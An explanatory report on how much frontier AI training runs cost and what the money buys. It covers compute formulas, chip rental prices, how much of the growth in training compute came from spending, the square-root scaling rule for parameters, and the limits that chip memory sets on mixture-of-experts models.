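# Investment and the Growth of Frontier AI Training Budgets

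## What does a training run cost, and what does the money buy?

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems of their day, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Each is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters, of which there can be hundreds of billions. In a training run, thousands of specialised chips process a body of data, much of it text that software has split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust the parameters step by step so that the model predicts the data better. A company conducts many experiments before the final run, which produces the model it releases.

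Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Chips have improved far more slowly, and developers made up most of the difference by spending more. Whether even more investment could speed up this growth or only sustain it depends first on what a dollar of training spending buys and which costs one includes.

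### From parameters and tokens to operations

A simple rule gives the training compute of most language models:

> training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six comes from two passes through the model. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so each token takes 2 FLOP per parameter. The backward pass works out how to change each parameter and takes about twice as much arithmetic, another 4 FLOP. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derived the rule this way, leaving out the operations that relate the tokens of a text to one another because these add little unless the model reads very long texts at once. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) checked the rule on Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The rule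 gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed count.

The word "active" matters because many models are now mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The unused parameters add no computation for that token, so a developer can increase the total parameter count without raising training compute in proportion.

Because the rule multiplies parameters by tokens, the same amount of compute can train a larger model on fewer tokens or a smaller one on more. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP, about 26 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B, could train a model with 1 trillion active parameters on 167 trillion tokens, or one with 2 trillion on 83 trillion. The rule doesn't determine which split works best.

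What counts as part of a training run is partly a matter of convention. The European Commission (2025), in its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, includes the computation used to generate private synthetic data for training, even for samples the developer discards. It excludes exploratory research that contributes only what people learned from it. Erben and colleagues would also exclude generating synthetic data, arguing that it changes no parameters and that other runs can reuse the data. As developers train more on the output of other models, this choice increasingly affects the measured size of a run, and therefore its cost.

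### From operations to dollars

What a developer pays for is chip time. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an Epoch AI analysis, convert operations into dollars like this:

> cost = FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could do each second if it never waited. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the run achieves. It is below one because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

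Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so at 35% utilisation it completes about 1.25 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would therefore take about 800 million chip-hours and cost $1.6 billion at $2 per chip-hour. Finishing it in three months would require about 370,000 chips. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s and could in principle finish the run in a little over three weeks.

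The answer is sensitive to its inputs:

| Assumptions for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 35% utilisation, $2 an hour | 800 million | $1.6 billion |
| 35% utilisation, $2.70 an hour | 800 million | $2.2 billion |
| 18% utilisation, $2 an hour | 1.56 billion | $3.1 billion |
| 15% utilisation, $3 an hour | 1.87 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 35% utilisation, $2 an hour, 8-bit arithmetic | 525 million | $1.0 billion |

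The last row uses the higher peak speed, 1.513 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, that Denain and Wu assume when a developer trains with shorter, less precise numbers. It keeps utilisation at 35%, which a real run might not reach.

Utilisation is the input that outsiders know least about. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its model database, gives 30–50% as typical of large runs, while Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives lower figures than the example, with 21% for the main stage of training once it was running steadily and 18% after counting the slow periods that followed restarts. In a later stage with very long texts the figure fell to 7.7%, though part of that fall probably comes from the counting method, which omits the operations that increase as texts lengthen. Reinforcement learning, in which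 a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving a score, also uses chips poorly because the model spends much of the time generating text, so a developer that moves its budget towards reinforcement learning gets fewer operations for the same money.

Engineers who only try to minimise operations can therefore choose the wrong design. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compares several mixture-of-experts designs on a cluster of 64 chips. At equal FLOP, one design with fewer active parameters led for much of training. The comparison changed when the researchers divided each model's FLOP by its utilisation to reflect the chip time a developer pays for.

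Chip rents also change. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by SemiAnalysis, a firm that surveys the chip rental market, puts the price of an H100 on a one-year contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. At 35% utilisation, that increase alone raises the cost of the example run from $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion. By April, most one-year contracts were priced between $2.10 and $2.70 an hour, according to the price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. An assumption of $2 an hour is therefore slightly low for a new one-year contract, though a lab that locked in its chips earlier may well pay less.

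### Run, cluster, company, industry

People use "the cost of AI training" for at least four different sums, and the largest is hundreds of times the smallest.

The amortised cost of a final run is the share of the hardware's value that the run uses up, plus energy. The chips still work when training ends, so one model should not be charged their full price. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, assumed that hardware loses about 28% of its value each year as better chips appear, and charged each run for the chip-hours it took. They estimated a cost of $40 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. Across the frontier models they studied, chips made up 44% of this cost on average, the rest of the servers 29%, networking 17% and energy 9%. Pricing the same runs at public cloud rates gave figures about twice as high. The $1.6 billion in the example is also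 a rental figure. A company that owned its chips would probably record a lower cost, but the gap should be less than twofold because long contracts are cheaper than the public rates.

Somebody must pay for the whole cluster before training can start. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware behind GPT-4 at $800 million, twenty times the amortised cost of the run. Clusters have since grown, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives $38 billion as the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre, including the building, electrical substations, servers and networking. Epoch AI estimates that this comes to about $8.5 billion a year when spread over the life of the equipment, with running costs added. The annual cost rises to $13 billion if the servers last three years and falls to $7 billion if they last seven. At $8.5 billion a year, a run that filled the whole site for three months would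 use up about $2.1 billion, or one-eighteenth of the purchase price.

A company's yearly compute bill covers everything it runs, including the service it provides to customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's bill, including infrastructure, came to almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone. Final runs are a modest part of such bills. Even within research compute, which excludes serving customers, Denain and Wu attribute only about $500 million of OpenAI's $5 billion in 2024 to the final runs of released models. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. They found shares of 23% and 12% at two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. These estimates are very uncertain and cover only three companies, but final runs had a small estimated share of research compute at all three. A lab could therefore make its final run much larger without new investment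 by moving money out of other research, though it would have fewer experiments to guide that run.

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets, which for AI are mainly chips, servers and data centres. The industry's AI capex is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI. Much of it comes from hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies, chiefly Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. They rent some of the capacity to labs and use some themselves. Epoch AI judges that most AI computing power probably does not go to frontier AI.

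These sums cannot be added together. When Anthropic rents a cluster, the owner recovers its capex through the rent, so adding the two counts the same chips twice. The sums can also grow at different rates. Capex can double while final runs stay the same size, if the new chips are used to serve customers.

### The growth identity

The cost formula also shows where growth in training compute can come from. Training compute is the money spent on a run multiplied by the FLOP each dollar buys, and so, from one year to the next:

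> growth in training compute = growth in spending × growth in FLOP per dollar

If spending triples in a year and a dollar buys 1.5 times as many operations, training compute rises 4.5-fold. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49-fold. Multiplied together, these give 5.2-fold growth, close to the fivefold yearly growth in training compute that Epoch AI measures. This relation is true by definition, so it doesn't explain why either factor grew. It does mean that investment can speed up the growth of training compute only by making at least one of the two factors grow faster.

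In the example, a dollar buys about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Faster chips, better utilisation and cheaper rent raise that number. But the rise in H100 rents between October 2025 and March 2026 cut FLOP per dollar by 28% for anyone renting that chip, so a developer would have needed a budget almost 40% larger to repeat the same run.

Longer runs need some care, because their place in the identity depends on which cost one uses. Suppose a lab trains on 185,000 chips for six months instead of 370,000 for three. The chip-hours are the same, and so is the rent. With amortised or rental costs, then, training for longer on the same chips simply counts as more spending. The price of the cluster behaves differently: the six-month run needs only half as many chips, at half the price, to do the same work. Anyone who measures spending by the cluster's price must add duration as a separate factor:

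> growth in training compute = growth in cluster price × growth in FLOP per second per dollar × growth in duration

This version assumes constant utilisation. Cottier and colleagues used the same reasoning to check their own results. They divided the 2.4-fold yearly growth in amortised cost by the 1.2-fold growth in training time, and so expected the price of clusters to double each year. Their direct estimate was 2.5-fold growth. They attributed the difference to the two calculations covering different models.

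Developers cannot keep lengthening training runs for long. Frontier runs usually last two to four months, and Erben and colleagues report a common view that none will ever exceed a year. Going from three months to twelve would give a one-time fourfold increase in training compute.

### Three ways money could change the trajectory

A one-off jump in spending makes training runs larger but does not change how fast they grow afterward. Suppose spending grows 3.5-fold a year and FLOP per dollar 1.5-fold, so that training compute grows a little over fivefold. A funder who paid for a run ten times larger than planned would reach that size about 17 months early. If budgets then resumed their growth from the higher level, every later run would also arrive 17 months early. If the funder could not raise spending again and budgets stayed flat, the original trend would catch up.

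Money can also matter by keeping up a growth rate that would otherwise fall. With flat budgets, training compute would grow only as fast as FLOP per dollar, and after three years runs would be about 3.4 times larger. With budgets still rising 3.5-fold a year, they would be about 145 times larger. In the second case, a chart of training compute would just show the existing trend continuing, so the effect of the investment is visible only by comparison with the growth that flat budgets would have produced.

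Sustained acceleration, a lasting increase in the growth rate itself, is by far the hardest to pay for. In the first year it looks the same as a jump, but spending must then keep rising by a larger multiple every year. To lift the growth of training compute from about fivefold to 7.5-fold a year, with FLOP per dollar improving as before, spending would have to grow fivefold a year instead of 3.5-fold. Starting from a $1.6 billion run, four years of growth at the old rate would lead to a run costing $240 billion, and at the new rate to one costing $1 trillion, about as much as the whole industry now invests in AI in a year. The $1 trillion would only rent the cluster, which would cost many times more to buy.

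## How much of the growth in training compute has come from spending?

Spending accounts for roughly three-quarters of the growth in frontier training compute since 2020, and better chips account for most of the rest. Growth factors multiply, so each one's share is measured by its number of doublings, which can be added. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, or 1.8 doublings, and chip performance per dollar has risen 1.49-fold a year, or almost 0.6 doublings. Together they make 2.4 doublings a year, or 5.2-fold growth, and spending accounts for 76% of those doublings.

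The close match with the fivefold growth in training compute is partly luck, because the figures cover different periods. Epoch AI measures training compute since 2020 and performance per dollar only since 2023, and its dashboard gives no period for the growth in costs. The rates are also uncertain. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold for compute and an interval of 1.36- to 1.66-fold for performance per dollar. Even if compute grew exactly fivefold, the uncertainty in performance per dollar would put spending's share of the growth between 69% and 81%.

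The split also changes from year to year. To measure performance per dollar, Epoch AI divided the combined peak speed of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. Performance per dollar improved by 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation that followed the H100. Fivefold growth in compute a year would have required spending to grow 4.7-fold a year at the slower rate and 2.5-fold at the faster one. Over a longer period, Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its P100 of 2016, an average improvement of 1.5-fold a year.

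### Three record runs

Comparing individual models avoids mismatched periods. The table uses Epoch AI's figures for compute and amortised cost (in 2023 dollars) for two OpenAI models and for Grok 4, from xAI (now SpaceXAI).

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $2 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $40 million | 5.3 × 10¹⁷ |
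| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | $500 million | 1.0 × 10¹⁸ |

From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute grew about 1,600-fold (4.2-fold per year), cost grew 250-fold (2.9-fold per year), and FLOP per dollar grew 6.5-fold (1.4-fold per year). Higher spending accounted for 75% of the doublings in compute, nearly the same share as in the dashboard's figures. The costs are rounded, and GPT-3's could be anywhere from $1.5 million to $2.5 million, but this uncertainty changes the share by only a few percentage points.

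Epoch AI split the growth in training compute since 2018 into physical causes, using models that ranked among the ten largest when they were released. The number of chips in a training run grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of runs 1.53-fold, and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. More chips and longer runs both cost money, and together they accounted for 73% of the doublings in compute. The true share from spending is probably somewhat higher, because faster chips also cost more. After adjusting for inflation, a GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as a P100 did.

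### How fast have costs risen?

The study by Cottier and colleagues is the main source on the growth of training costs. Its revised version covers 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute at its release. Amortised costs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) summarises the first version, with a sample of up to 45 models and nearly the same growth rate. Release date explains only 58% of the variation in the logarithm of cost, so individual models can lie far from the trend.

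Training costs were estimated in three ways. Estimates based on public cloud prices were higher than those based on amortisation but grew at almost the same rate, 2.5-fold a year, so the choice between these two methods matters little for the trend.

For their third method, they estimated the full cost of developing GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra (Google) and OPT-175B (Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3), including experiments and the pay of researchers and engineers. Hardware made up 47–64% of the total, staff 29–49% and energy 2–6%. Excluding equity, which was much of the staff cost, the staff share was at most about a third. GPT-3's paper lists 25 contributors and GPT-4's lists 284, yet staff took a similar share of both budgets because hardware costs also rose, from $4 million to $90 million. Developing a larger model therefore requires more spending on staff as well as chips, but the spending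 on staff doesn't add training compute.

Estimates of cost growth depend heavily on how one prices Google's chips. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and at the time did not sell them, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what they cost to make or what they would have sold for. These estimates are well below what other companies pay Nvidia. In Epoch AI's data, Gemini Ultra used 2.4 times as much compute as GPT-4 but cost three-quarters as much. When the researchers left out models trained on TPUs, estimated cost growth rose to about threefold a year, though only 22 models remained.

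That partly explains why the dashboard's figure of 3.5-fold is so much higher than 2.4-fold. Newer data can't be the whole reason, because the Epoch AI cost data behind the table above run to July 2025, include Grok 4 and still show 2.4-fold growth across all large models. The choice of models probably matters more. Early frontier models included image classifiers and game-playing systems, and some were expensive for their time. OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, cost $4 million in 2019, twice as much as GPT-3 the following year. Including such models raises the start of the trend line and makes it less steep. Language models began smaller and grew faster, and the dashboard's figure for compute covers only them. This explanation is partly a guess, since Epoch AI does not describe the method behind the 3.5-fold figure on the dashboard.

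Spending explains less of the growth under the lower estimate. Training compute among the ten largest models grew 4.2-fold a year after 2018, and 2.4-fold annual growth in cost would account for 61% of the doublings in compute. FLOP per dollar would then have had to rise 1.75-fold a year, faster than the 1.38-fold improvement in chips that Cottier and colleagues assumed. But they measured that improvement at a fixed 32-bit precision, and developers made extra gains by switching to shorter number formats, which is hard to repeat indefinitely. A reasonable range for spending's share is therefore 60–80%, with the upper half more likely for recent language models.

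### The faster growth before 2018

Training compute once grew much faster than it does now. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown about 11.5-fold a year. If that pace had continued from GPT-3 onwards, the largest run of July 2025 would have used about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, 160 times as much as Grok 4. At Grok 4's cost per operation, that run would have cost about $80 billion.

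Using data to May 2024, Epoch AI estimates that growth in training compute slowed around 2018, to 4.2-fold a year. Including two versions of AlphaGo, the Go-playing system from Google's DeepMind, lowers that rate to 3.3-fold because they raise the starting point. Both used most of their compute to simulate games. Growth for language models slowed around mid-2020, when the largest of them caught up with the largest models of other kinds.

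Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments were small compared with the computing power developers could already get, so developers could scale up quickly once they saw that larger models worked better. Beyond about 10²² FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters. Early training budgets were certainly small. Google's translation system GNMT, a very large model for 2016, cost about $200,000 to train, so a tenfold increase in spending would have taken another $1.8 million. A tenfold increase from Grok 4 would take another $4.5 billion. If this explanation is right, the growth of the early 2010s is a poor guide to what investment can do now, because it depended on cheap, unused capacity.

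### What if budgets had stayed flat?

Suppose no developer had ever spent more on a run than OpenAI spent on GPT-3. Training compute would then have followed the hardware trend, the growth that better price-performance alone would give. The calculation starts from GPT-3 in May 2020 and applies 1.49-fold growth for the six and a half years to November 2026:

> 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP × 1.49^6.44 ≈ 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP

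If budgets had stayed flat, the largest run today would be about 13 times the size of GPT-3's, a fifth of GPT-4's and less than a hundredth of Grok 4's. Actual runs passed that size between April 2022, when Google released PaLM (2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP), and March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, so the frontier would be about four years behind. The gap would also keep widening, since at this pace runs would not reach the size of Grok 4's until the end of 2038.

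The result depends on a growth rate that Epoch AI measured only from 2023 onward. The 90% interval for that rate puts the flat-budget run between 2 × 10²⁴ and 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. As a simpler check, $2 million would have bought 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in July 2025 at Grok 4's cost per operation. Starting from OpenAI Five's cost of $4 million instead of $2 million would double all these figures. None of these changes would make the flat-budget run as large as GPT-4's.

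The counterfactual may still overstate how much hardware would have improved without growth in spending. Chip companies pay for new designs out of sales, and with flat training budgets they would have had less reason to develop chips for AI. Models would presumably still have improved with smaller training runs, since Epoch AI attributes about two-thirds of the improvement in language models over the previous decade to scale, and some of the rest would have come anyway.

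### The largest runs in late 2026

In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, by then more than a year old, as the largest known training run. Epoch AI estimated that the run used 246 million H100-hours, based on xAI's statements about the chips behind the earlier Grok 3 and an assumption about how far the company had scaled up. It then estimated the cost in two ways, from rental rates of about $2 an hour and from chip depreciation plus electricity, and got $490 million both times. The agreement supports the price per chip-hour, but both calculations use the same estimate of hours, which relies partly on xAI's often vague public statements.

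The estimates of compute and chip time are somewhat inconsistent. To perform 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 246 million hours, the chips would have had to reach 57% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, whereas large runs typically reach 30–50%. xAI may have used faster 8-bit arithmetic for part of the work. Otherwise, the run was smaller than estimated, or it used more chip time and cost more. At 35% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, it would have cost $800 million.

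Only rougher guesses are available for Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Outside analysts have suggested figures from 5 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP based on Anthropic's chip supply, so it may have matched Grok 4 or used two to three times as much. There appears to be no comparable estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6, Google's Gemini 4 or SpaceXAI's Grok 5. Grok 5 was being trained at the Colossus 2 data centre in May 2026, according to a SpaceX stock-market filing quoted in Willison (2026), but the quoted passage does not include the size of the run.

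New flagship models are also not always bigger than the last. Earlier GPT models were each about a hundred times larger than their predecessors, and GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to continue the pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, the model before it. OpenAI was then rapidly expanding reinforcement learning and other post-training, the stages that follow a model's initial training on text. These stages had started small, so they could grow quickly without making the whole run larger. Epoch AI expected this to stop being possible within about a year, and expected GPT-6 to need much more compute than GPT-5.

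Gaps in the record make it hard to judge the best-known forecast of training costs. Cottier and colleagues extended their 2.4-fold trend from GPT-4 and predicted that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. They also cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in 2024 that he expected a run costing close to $1 billion that year. Grok 4 cost more than the roughly $300 million that the trend implied for July 2025, but the highest recorded cost then stopped rising. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg's chart of the costliest run in Epoch AI's database still showed a maximum in the hundreds of millions of dollars in July 2026.

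No training run with a published estimate has confirmed the forecast, although an undisclosed one may well have. At the costs per operation used so far, the guesses of Claude Mythos's training compute imply a cost between $500 million and $2.1 billion. Under the agreement in SpaceX's filing, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity, which is more than the forecast cost of an entire run, so lack of money is unlikely to have been the obstacle.

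### How much depends on undisclosed models?

In mid-2025 Epoch AI counted 33 models that had probably used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Eight had no compute figure, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For many others, Epoch AI estimated compute from test scores, using models of known size to relate the two. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

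The two largest figures from that period, for Grok 3 and Grok 4, both rely on xAI's statements. The measured growth of the frontier changes considerably if one leaves them out or adds Claude Mythos:

| Largest run counted | Estimated FLOP | Yearly growth since GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | 3.1-fold |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 3.5-fold |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 4.2-fold |
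| Claude Mythos, April 2026, low guess | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3.5-fold |
| Claude Mythos, April 2026, high guess | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 4.2-fold |

All these rates are below fivefold a year, partly because GPT-3 was exceptionally large for its time. The same calculation starting from Google's Meena, the largest language model of early 2020, gives growth of 4.7-fold a year up to Grok 4. Epoch AI fits its trend to the five largest models at any time, so the trend depends less on any single model. Still, if the largest training runs had grown fivefold a year since GPT-3, the largest in November 2026 would use about 10²⁸ FLOP, twenty times as much as Grok 4. No developer has disclosed a run that large.

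Missing data affects estimates of recent growth more than the long-run average. If the compute estimate for the latest model is off by a factor of 2.2 in either direction, a growth rate of fivefold a year measured over five years could be anywhere from 4.3-fold to 5.9-fold. Over two years, the same error gives a range of 3.4-fold to 7.4-fold. The data since 2020 are good enough to show that most of the growth in training compute came from spending, but not whether the investment boom of 2025 and 2026 has already made compute grow faster.

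## How many more parameters does a larger budget buy?

With ten times the budget, a developer can usefully train a model with only about three times as many active parameters. The rest of the money pays for training on more text, which a larger model needs to benefit from its size. Total parameters can grow faster in a mixture-of-experts model, but all of them must fit in the memory of the chips that run it.

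### The square-root rule

The standard measure of how well a language model predicts text is its loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their final losses:

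> L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E, A, B, α and β are fitted values. E is the loss that would remain even for a perfect model, because text is not fully predictable. The reducible loss is the sum of A/N^α, which shrinks as the model grows, and B/D^β, which shrinks as it trains on more text. These models were dense, so they used every parameter for every token, and N is both the active and the total parameter count.

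For a given training compute C, a larger model must train on fewer tokens, because C ≈ 6ND. At the best size, a slightly larger model would gain exactly as much from its extra parameters as it would lose from having less text. Setting the derivative of L to zero puts that point where

> α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

Replacing D with C/(6N) and solving for N gives

> N ∝ C^(β/(α+β))

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If α and β are equal, the exponent is one half, and the best parameter count grows as the square root of compute. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) argues that the second method is biased, but the other two gave similar answers without it.

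With an exponent of one half, parameters and tokens each grow as the square root of compute, so ten times the compute supports 3.2 times as many of both. If compute grows fivefold a year, active parameters can grow 2.2-fold a year. Training a model with ten times the active parameters on ten times the text takes a hundred times the compute. For the example run of 10²⁷ FLOP, that would raise the cost from $1.6 billion to $160 billion at the same price per operation.

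The ratio of tokens to parameters is less certain than the exponent. Hoffmann's results suggest about 20 tokens per parameter, so the best model for 10²⁷ FLOP would have 2.9 trillion parameters and train on 58 trillion tokens. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) estimates a ratio of 60, give or take 38, for a different family of models. At 60, the best model would have 1.7 trillion parameters. Whatever the ratio is, if it stays constant as compute grows, the best model size grows as the square root of compute.

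### Why the earlier rule was steeper

Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that the best parameter count grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute. Under that rule, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. Developers mostly followed it. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, and Microsoft and Nvidia's Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion, yet all three were trained on 270–300 billion tokens.

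Hoffmann and colleagues tested the new rule by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the text (1.4 trillion tokens). Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

Researchers disagree about what went wrong in the earlier study. Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of training, but Kaplan's team took the losses for short runs from the middle of longer ones, before the rate had come down. This made short runs look worse than they were. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute much of the gap between the two studies to Kaplan's team not counting the parameters that convert tokens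 into numbers, which make up a large share of a small model.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reports the most direct test. It first reproduced a version of Kaplan's result, with an exponent of 0.88, then corrected one thing at a time. Counting the operations in the model's last layer lowered the exponent to 0.70, fixing the warm-up at the start of training lowered it to 0.60, and tuning the optimiser lowered it to 0.52. None of this required lowering the learning rate at the end of training, so Hoffmann's explanation is probably not the main one, though the square-root rule holds either way.

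### Diminishing returns in loss

When a developer splits compute optimally between parameters and data, both reducible terms of the loss shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)). Hoffmann's fitted values, α = 0.339 and β = 0.285, give an exponent of −0.155, so ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 30%.

That fit was faulty because the fitting software stopped too early, as Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found in *Chinchilla Scaling* after recovering 240 of the original results from a published chart. The faulty fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla used 20. Their corrected fit implies about 20 and a somewhat larger gain from compute. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) drops the formula and fits the losses with a small neural network. *Neural Scaling Universality* keeps a formula but fixes its exponents at values equivalent to one third for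 both parameters and data.

| Estimate | Parameters at 10× compute | Fall in reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, formula | 2.9× | 30% |
| *On the origin of neural scaling laws* | 3.0× | 31% |
| *Neural Scaling Universality* | 3.2× | 32% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 3.3× | 34% |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the later estimates seem to rely on the same reconstructed experiments. Still, 30% is a reasonable figure, though perhaps slightly low. Each halving of the reducible loss multiplies the compute required by the same factor, between 49 and 88.

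Ten times the compute lowers the total loss only slightly, but small differences in loss can matter a great deal to users. With Besiroglu's values, the best dense model for 10²⁷ FLOP has a loss of 1.859, of which only 0.042 is reducible, and the best for 10²⁸ FLOP has a loss of 1.845. The same formula gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a difference of about 1%, and Chinchilla scored almost eight points higher on MMLU. These figures don't show whether such improvements earn revenue.

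All of this extrapolates the formula far beyond its evidence. Hoffmann's experiments at fixed compute went up to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a 300,000th of the example run, and they already showed signs that the best size grows more slowly at high compute. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a differently shaped formula. On one set of runs, its error in predicting the losses of models larger than those in the fit was about a third of the Chinchilla formula's, but the two did almost equally well much further beyond the fitted range.

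### Idle parameters and the memory limit

In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain separate blocks of parameters called experts, and the model sends each token through only a few of them. In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained such models at several fixed compute budgets. As they raised the ratio of total to active parameters, the best model had more total parameters, fewer active ones and a lower loss. The inactive parameters add capacity, and having fewer active ones leaves compute to train on more text.

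Earlier research found no point at which increasing the share of idle parameters stopped helping, provided that memory was unlimited. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* confirms this for models with up to 98.5% of their parameters idle. But it also finds that, with five days on four servers of Nvidia B200 chips, models with more than 96% idle ran too slowly to complete the planned number of operations, and the best design had a lower share idle.

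Active parameters still grow roughly with the square root of compute. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) gives a theory in which they grow no faster than this. Total parameters can grow faster only while the ratio of total to active parameters rises. In *Model size scaling in 2023 2031*, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on the forum LessWrong, reads Abnar's results as showing that the best number of tokens per active parameter doubles when the ratio goes from 8 to 30. If a developer raises the ratio by that much while increasing compute tenfold, active parameters grow 2.2-fold and total parameters 8.4-fold.

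Memory then limits how many parameters a model can have. Parameters are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory attached to each chip, and the chips must keep reading them to generate text. At 8 bits, or one byte, each, 10 trillion parameters take up 10 terabytes, the total HBM of 125 H100s. Those chips also need links much faster than ordinary network connections, because each token may need experts on several chips at every layer.

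The table shows the HBM in one tightly linked group of chips, based on figures from *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*. The last column assumes 8-bit parameters and leaves half the memory for the text the model is working on.

| System | HBM per group | Parameters that fit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 server | 0.64 TB | 0.3 trillion |
| Amazon Trainium 2 Ultra | 6 TB | 3 trillion |
| Google TPU v6e | 8 TB | 4 trillion |
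| Nvidia GB200 rack | 14 TB | 7 trillion |
| Nvidia GB300 rack | 20 TB | 10 trillion |
| Nvidia Rubin Ultra "Kyber" rack (planned) | 110 TB | 55 trillion |

Twice as many parameters fit if they are stored in 4 bits. A company can also spread a model's layers over several groups, but each token must then pass through the groups in turn. Nesov aims for at most 80 tokens a second per user, with the model producing three at a time, so each pass can take 37.5 milliseconds. Reading the full memory of a GB300 rack takes 36 milliseconds, which rules out a second rack. Reading the next generation's memory takes 13 milliseconds, so four racks would work. The limit is soft, since the Chinese lab DeepSeek designed its V3 model to run with its experts spread across servers, though this loses some efficiency. How much HBM a given budget buys depends on memory prices.

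### From GPT-3 to multi-trillion models

Until 2022, developers published their parameter counts, which rose quickly. Some mixture-of-experts research models had already passed a trillion. With GPT-4, OpenAI declined for the first time to give a figure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO sees end of an era in number of parameters*. The news site Semafor reported one trillion, and later rumours put the count at 1.8 trillion.

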